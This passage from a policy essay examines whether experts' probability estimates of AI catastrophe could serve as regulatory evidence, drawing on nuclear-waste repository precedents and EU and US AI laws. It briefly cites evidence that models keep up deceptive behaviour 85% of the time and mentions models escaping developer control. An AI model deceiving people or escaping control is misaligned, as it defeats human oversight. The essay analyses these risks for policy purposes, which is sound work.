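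The experts' estimates of the chance of success, which must lie between 0 and 1, were fairly close together. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more. The spread also grew as the hacking tasks got harder, so the panel agreed least about the most capable AI, which regulators would most want to know about.

Multiplying the factors doesn't remove that uncertainty. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. Splitting a question makes the final answer more precise only if people can estimate the parts better than the whole. It still shows where people disagree, as it did when a member of one WIPP futures team raised his estimate from 7% to 70% after working through it step by step.

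Murray and colleagues also had language models play the experts, which let them cover all nine kinds of attack. The AI panel roughly matched the humans on probabilities, gave lower estimates for quantities, and was less uncertain. Agreement among similar models is poor evidence that their answer is right. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of scenarios in an earlier study correlated only moderately with people's ratings. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

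### Whether to ask at all

Three months before the tournament began, two of its organisers published a warning about the method. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly because of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". They wanted to improve such forecasts, and the tournament went ahead.

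Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that a probability needs a defined set of possible events, and that for advanced AI "the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated". An analyst of new drugs knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often it occurs, whereas an analyst of AI may not have thought of the harm that matters most.

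The objection is weaker against a question like LEAP's, which defines catastrophe by its result. Researchers don't have to list every way a tenth of humanity could die to ask whether it will happen. But an expert's answer still depends on the ways that come to mind, and a panel that has overlooked one will be too confident and have no way to notice.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a specific street corner in Atlanta. Separating the teams is sensible because someone who has spent weeks writing a scenario is likely to find it believable. However, adding up the scenarios gives only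 a lower limit on the total risk, and the underwriters would have no more past AI disasters to work from than the tournament's experts had.

The argument for eliciting these probabilities is that people act on them whether or not they state them. A company that releases a model has in effect judged the danger small enough. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a phrase like "serious risk" does not. Hora and colleagues had defended the WIPP panels in much the same way.

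Numbers can also help to compare precautions. The biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if companies also secured their models against misuse and firms that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers. Such a comparison might hold even if both estimates are too high or too low. But Active Site's trial is a reason for caution here too, because the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, and it made no measurable difference.

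An AI probability may be most useful for working out what evidence would change it. From May 2022 to October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method called conditional trees, which is meant to find near-term questions whose answers would shift people's forecasts of AI catastrophe. Such questions are hard to find, as the tournament shows. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so most of those indicators will give neither group much reason to change its mind.

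## Would these probabilities count as evidence for an AI regulator?

The rules for Yucca Mountain required DOE to estimate how often magma would hit the repository, and they set the frequency below which DOE could leave volcanoes out of its assessment. None of the main AI rules in Europe and the United States both requires a probability estimate and sets a threshold, and most do neither. A regulator who received one of the published estimates of AI catastrophe would first have to work out which legal question to apply it to.

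### What the AI rules ask for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Companies can show they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before a company puts a model on the market, the Code has it estimate both quantities for every large-scale risk it identifies. The estimates can be in words or numbers. One of the Code's examples pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and another pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

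The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers that it writes itself. It usually defines the tiers by what a model can do, although it may add risk estimates. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code lists expert panels as one way to gather background information, and companies may use surveys and combined forecasts to estimate when their models will reach the next tier. The Code has no equivalent of EPA's conditions for running a panel.

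The American state laws do not mention probabilities. California's law, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish how they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

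New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). An earlier draft required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Forum's *California's SB 53*. The change matters for elicited probabilities because a 1% chance of mass death can be foreseeable and material but is hardly probable. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled on the other two. It adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

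### Who would have to prove it

DOE has to persuade the NRC before it can bury any waste, but an AI company needs no such permission under these rules. In Europe it writes a justification for accepting the risks, sends it to the Commission's AI Office and releases the model. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date. In Illinois the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The attorney general would ordinarily have to prove the violation.

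In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would put an even heavier burden on the government. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

In a nuclear licensing case, the applicant bears the burden of proof. In Skull Valley, the board found the consortium's estimate of how pilots would behave unproven, so the consortium had to find another way to show that its site was safe. Under the federal bill, the government would offer the estimate instead, and the company could release its model if the judge found the estimate unproven.

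The published figures would not help the government much. LEAP's median expert gave all AI systems together a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid, or about 0.2% a year. A judge would have trouble calling that risk imminent or attributing it to one model.

Elicited probabilities might matter more under a less prominent provision of the California and Illinois laws, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they make them in good faith. A company could cite a well-documented panel as evidence that it published a low estimate in good faith. But if the panel returned a high estimate, the company would find it risky to publish anything reassuring, so lawyers might advise companies against holding a panel at all. EPA's rule gave DOE a similar reason to keep its judgments informal at WIPP.

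### Could testing replace the panel?

EPA and the NRC told DOE not to use an expert panel in place of data it could reasonably collect. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but companies can test whether a model finds flaws in software, and Active Site's trial tested whether models help beginners with laboratory work. A regulator who followed EPA's rule would not accept an expert's guess on either question.

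Applied strictly to the cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues, the rule would exclude the experts' estimates of an attacker's chance of success, because companies can measure something close to it by having models attack practice networks. The other factors, such as the number of attackers, depend on criminals and their victims, so a regulator would still rely on the experts for those. This is awkward because the experts agreed best on the chance of success.

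Test results also leave large gaps. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. But experts still do not know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

Some of the tests do not exist yet. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for large-scale AI risks as still in development. EPA accepted lack of time as a reason for using expert judgment, but its guidance asked DOE to estimate how long the missing experiments would have taken. AI companies face no comparable demand. Martino Lena points out that they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that they made these decisions.

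Nevada complained in 1996 that DOE could decide for itself which data could not be obtained. The problem is worse with AI because a company that keeps its model private also controls who can run the missing experiment. The AI Office's power to run its own evaluations partly remedies this.

### Names, reasons and independence

EPA required at least five experts for a panel. AI studies easily meet that requirement, since 214 people completed all three rounds of MIT's survey. Their documentation is weaker, because they publish medians, means and ranges for whole groups and nothing like the volcano experts' signed summaries. Without such summaries, a regulator cannot call an expert to a hearing or discover that a low figure rests on one assumption, as the Boston team's rested on the assumption that oil drilling would end.

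People who work for an AI company may be franker if they are anonymous. The regulator could keep the experts' names confidential, but then neither the company nor its opponents could question them.

Independence is harder to judge. In Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and evaluated, and that AI companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. EPA's requirement that two-thirds of a panel come from outside DOE and its contractors could be adapted to AI companies, but it would not correct a bias that outsiders share. For example, many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetups, which would have made few of them insiders under such a rule. The NRC's remedy of balancing the panel and declaring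 possible conflicts fits this problem better.

### One model or all of AI

A regulator usually has to decide about one model, under one legal definition, for a limited time. Most panels have estimated the danger from all AI up to 2050 or 2100. LEAP's question about a smaller disaster and California's definition both use a figure of about 50 deaths, but LEAP's financial threshold is a hundred times higher, and the law also restricts how the harm comes about. The median expert gave a 62% chance of LEAP's smaller disaster by 2050, but a regulator can't work out from that how dangerous next month's model is.

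Jason Abaluck, a Yale economist, gives a template for a more useful question in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). Every forecast would specify the company's action, the harm, the deadline, the places covered and the model's causal role. In his example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the general public before June 2028 without extra biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an incident to which the model substantially contributed kills at least a million people.

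Even that leaves out what would happen if the company held the model back. Suppose experts put the chance of a million deaths from any AI-assisted attack in that year at 0.5% if the company releases its model and 0.45% if it does not, because rivals sell similar ones. If regulators applied a limit to the 0.5%, they would hold the company responsible for a risk it mostly did not create. Applying the limit to the difference of 0.05 percentage points would be fairer to the company, but if regulators judged every developer that way, each might pass while the total risk kept rising. This problem did not arise at Yucca Mountain because the repository had no competitors. Abaluck agrees that regulators would ideally know how much each possible intervention changes the risk, but he settles for simpler forecasts because the answers would depend heavily on the details of the intervention.

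### Ten experts and a 2% limit

The NRC told DOE in its guidance to report significantly different views separately. AI studies only partly do this. The Forecasting Research Institute often publishes the range covering the middle half of its panel's answers, but a quarter of the panel gave answers above that range. MIT reports that its experts disagreed sharply, but its headline figures average their answers.

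Suppose a regulator rejects any model with more than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten experts estimate that chance for one model. Five say 0.1% and five say 10%. The model fails if the regulator uses the arithmetic mean, which is about 5%, but passes if it uses the geometric mean, which is 1%. The table shows the results for other splits of the panel.

| Experts who say 10% | Experts who say 0.1% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
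|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 8 | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 7.0% | 2.5% |

Two worried experts out of ten are enough to block the model under the arithmetic mean, but under the geometric mean it takes seven. With two to six worried experts, the outcome depends on which mean the regulator uses. The median does not help, because it jumps from 0.1% to 10% when the number of worried experts rises from four to six.

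At Yucca Mountain, all three ways of averaging the ten volcano estimates gave a result above the screening threshold. In the AI example, the three averages do not all exceed the threshold, because the experts form two camps whose answers differ by a factor of 100. Real panels can be further apart. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group gave existential catastrophe from AI a 0.1% chance and a concerned group gave it 25%.

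A regulator who wants to limit expected harm, and has no reason to trust one camp more than the other, should use the arithmetic mean. But the regulator must choose the formula before seeing any answers, or the losing side will reasonably suspect that it was chosen to fit the result. The regulator should also report each camp's figure beside the average, since nobody on this panel believes 5%. The model passes by a factor of 20 on one view and fails by a factor of five on the other. Seeing that split, which the average hides, gives the regulator a reason to look for evidence about which camp is right.

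The regulator would also have to set the limit before the panel reports its probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that no one had published an authoritative and generally accepted set of limits for severe AI risks. Most existing thresholds are in AI companies' own safety frameworks and describe capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. If a regulator picked 2% only after a panel had reported 1% or 5%, the limit would carry little authority.

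Some companies already act on forecasts. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The threshold covers a speed-up that is either observed or expected. Acting on a forecast lets a company prepare before the danger arrives, without waiting for proof. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and made the forecast itself, so nobody outside the company had to accept either. Anthropic's draft federal bill would hold the government to a much stricter standard of imminence.

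### What a volcano panel did not have to deal with

The ten experts at Yucca Mountain could base their probabilities on past eruptions, though they disagreed about which ones to count. An AI panel has no past catastrophes to count. Data on smaller incidents may partly make up for this. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries. After a few years, regulators could compare forecasts of such incidents with the number reported. Extrapolating from them to a catastrophe would still be risky, because the models causing the incidents will change from year to year.

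Expert assessments may also be too slow for AI. The 1996 volcano study took 18 months and the earthquake study took three years, but the mountain barely changed in that time. An AI company may replace its model before a panel at the highest SSHAC level finishes assessing it. LEAP's survey on major risks took only about three weeks, but faster methods like this leave experts less time to argue with each other and correct mistakes.

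Unlike a volcano, AI companies and the people who misuse their models also react to licensing decisions, so the probability of harm depends on what the regulator does with the forecast. This makes forecasts hard to check. If a regulator pauses every model with a forecast above 5%, the forecast event can no longer happen in the way the forecasters assumed. Only the lower forecasts can be tested, so the regulator could not detect an evaluator that greatly exaggerated the highest risks.

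Most of the evidence is also private. Clark County's lawyers could quote Charles Connor's doubts about the missing seismic images because the panel had published them. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, and its public records law exempts the reports they send the state on internal use of their models. There are good reasons for redaction, especially where details would help attackers, but a panel that relies on public information may know much less than the company it is assessing.

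### What is easier with AI

The AI regulator has the large advantage that a forecast for the next 12 months is useful and can be replaced when it expires, whereas a nuclear waste regulator may have to consider the politics of New Mexico in the year 7000. Withdrawing a model is also much easier than digging up waste from a sealed mine, unless the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

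Short horizons also make scoring possible. Cooke's method needs seed questions, and there are many in AI, such as questions about release dates, benchmark results and security incidents. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 independent events a 5% chance each. If the true chance is 20% each, the probability that two or fewer happen is less than 1%. One year of forecasts could therefore reveal serious overconfidence, which was impossible with eruption frequencies.

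Scores would not settle how large the long-run risk is, because accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with how worried people were about the long run. Scores would be most useful for estimates of the individual steps that lead to a catastrophe. Calleo's warning about related seed questions also applies, since one unexpectedly strong model can move dozens of benchmark results at once.

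### Limits and tripwires

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want numerical limits on risk so that regulators can tell when a model is approaching one. They propose to estimate risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities influence others. Analysts fill the boxes with test results, incident data and expert judgment, and changing one box updates all those that depend on it. The worked example is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing happens constantly, so analysts have data for many of the boxes. A network for loss of control over AI would rely on expert judgment for nearly all of them, and a 2% limit would then have the problem shown in the table above.

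A regulator could also use a panel only once, while writing the rules. The panel would help decide which capabilities make an unacceptable risk likely enough to act on, and companies would then test their models for those capabilities. Schuett and colleagues asked their experts about several options, including deriving capability limits from risk limits in this way, and found no consensus on how to justify any specific limit. The approach still has a legal advantage in the United States, where courts defer to an agency's predictions when it writes a rule, as in *Baltimore Gas*, but not to a government's predictions when it must prove its case against a single model.

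Abaluck would use forecasts as tripwires. An outside agency would run several AI systems that could read every leading laboratory's code, training records and research notes. Each system would forecast dangerous events one, three, six and 12 months ahead. If the probabilities rose too far, he thinks the natural response would be to pause development of more advanced models until the probabilities fell again. The agency would first have to show that the systems' forecasts compare well with human forecasters'.

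That condition looks more achievable than it did when Abaluck wrote in June 2026. He found the best models about as accurate as the median member of the public and still behind proven superforecasters. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a statistical tie between teams of the best AI forecasters and professional human forecasters. But the questions in such contests have answers within months, so a tie does not show that anyone can forecast a biological disaster.

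Abaluck does not set a threshold, but says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would plainly call for action. He suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the individual risks, which would understate the total if the risks were largely separate. To protect trade secrets, his evaluators would release only their probabilities and give their explanations to the regulator under seal. A company facing a pause would want to see those explanations, and a court might well agree that it should.

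These forecasts would be better used to trigger something less severe than a pause. When the volcano panel's mean exceeded the screening threshold, DOE had to model an eruption but did not have to give up the site. Similarly, an AI forecast above a tripwire could lead to an inspection or extra tests, whose results the company could dispute. A false alarm would then waste some time and money, so a regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence than it would need for a pause.

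### Two numbers instead of one

Lohn objects to single probabilities because they combine randomness with ignorance. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three hidden sides. Judging by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. Only one side in six is known to have a star, and he calls this share Belief. Four sides in six could have one, since two are known to be blank, and he calls this share Plausibility. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

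The answers can show what experts disagree about. An expert who says 25% might have solid evidence on both sides, or might have almost no evidence, with three times as much against a catastrophe as for it. In the second case, Belief could be 0.1% and Plausibility 99.7%. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned groups in the study he cites could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it.

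These two numbers correspond roughly to the two ways of assigning the burden of proof. A government that has to prove danger needs a high Belief, while a company that has to prove safety needs a low Plausibility. With as much ignorance as Lohn describes, Belief would often be close to zero and Plausibility close to one, so whichever side had the burden would lose. Even if the numbers accurately reflected the state of knowledge, the outcome would depend on which side the law required to prove its case.

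Combining experts is harder, too. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, and works out several combinations.

| How the analyst treats the rest of each expert's answer | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| As evidence against, with conflict between the experts counted as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| As evidence against, with the conflict shared out in proportion | 4.2% | 4.2% |

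All three methods treat the experts as independent sources of evidence. If the experts have read the same papers, a method closer to averaging is more appropriate. The most common such method gives about 17% when neither expert admits any ignorance. The result in every row would fail a 2% limit, but at least one would meet a 10% limit. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming, and that experts may have less practice with these questions than with stating probabilities.

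### Safeguards without a probability

An AI regulator could use a stylized scenario, as the NRC did for drilling at Yucca Mountain. It could assume, for example, that a capable criminal group tries to steal the model or that a determined user tries to get past its safeguards, and require the company to show how well its defences hold. Nobody would have to estimate how many such groups exist, which is one of the quantities Murray's experts could not agree on.

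The European Commission's Code already contains parts of this. Companies name the kinds of attacker their security must withstand, make their safeguards robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them, and give outside evaluators access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But the companies write their own scenarios, whereas the NRC wrote the borehole scenario for DOE, so a company could make its test easy by choosing a weak attacker. If the regulator wrote and published the scenarios, it would prevent this and let the public compare companies.

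Fixed scenarios can also leave out the danger that matters most. Carpenter and colleagues' objection that nobody can list every relevant AI disaster applies even more strongly to a short official list than to a panel. EPA could assume present-day drilling for 10,000 years because its purpose was to avoid speculation, but an AI scenario based on last year's models could soon become too easy a test. The regulator would have to revise the list often and would still need judgment, including expert judgment, to choose what goes on it.

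Political support for strict safeguards is uncertain too. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a Delphi study at the research organisation RAND in which 24 American experts rated 11 kinds of policy in early 2025. The experts rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks. Illinois made audits mandatory about 18 months later, which suggests that panels can misjudge what is politically possible as well as what is dangerous.

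The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject these probabilities as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can get a probability from comparable past events, from a well-tested theory of how the event happens, or from personal judgment. They say the first two are missing for human extinction from AI, and nobody can check the third, because scoring barely penalizes a forecaster who greatly overestimates a rare event. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

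The repository record gives critics of these probabilities considerable support. Regulators accepted elicited probabilities for volcanoes, which had left a geological record, but the Academy's committee found no scientific basis for estimating the probability of future drilling. The critics' argument is weaker against forecasts that a specific step will occur within a year, which people can score against the outcome, and against conditional estimates that only compare two precautions. It also does not show that a government may do nothing. The NRC gave up on estimating the probability of drilling but still required DOE to plan for it. A government that dismissed the AI estimates and required no precautions would be treating an unknown probability as zero.
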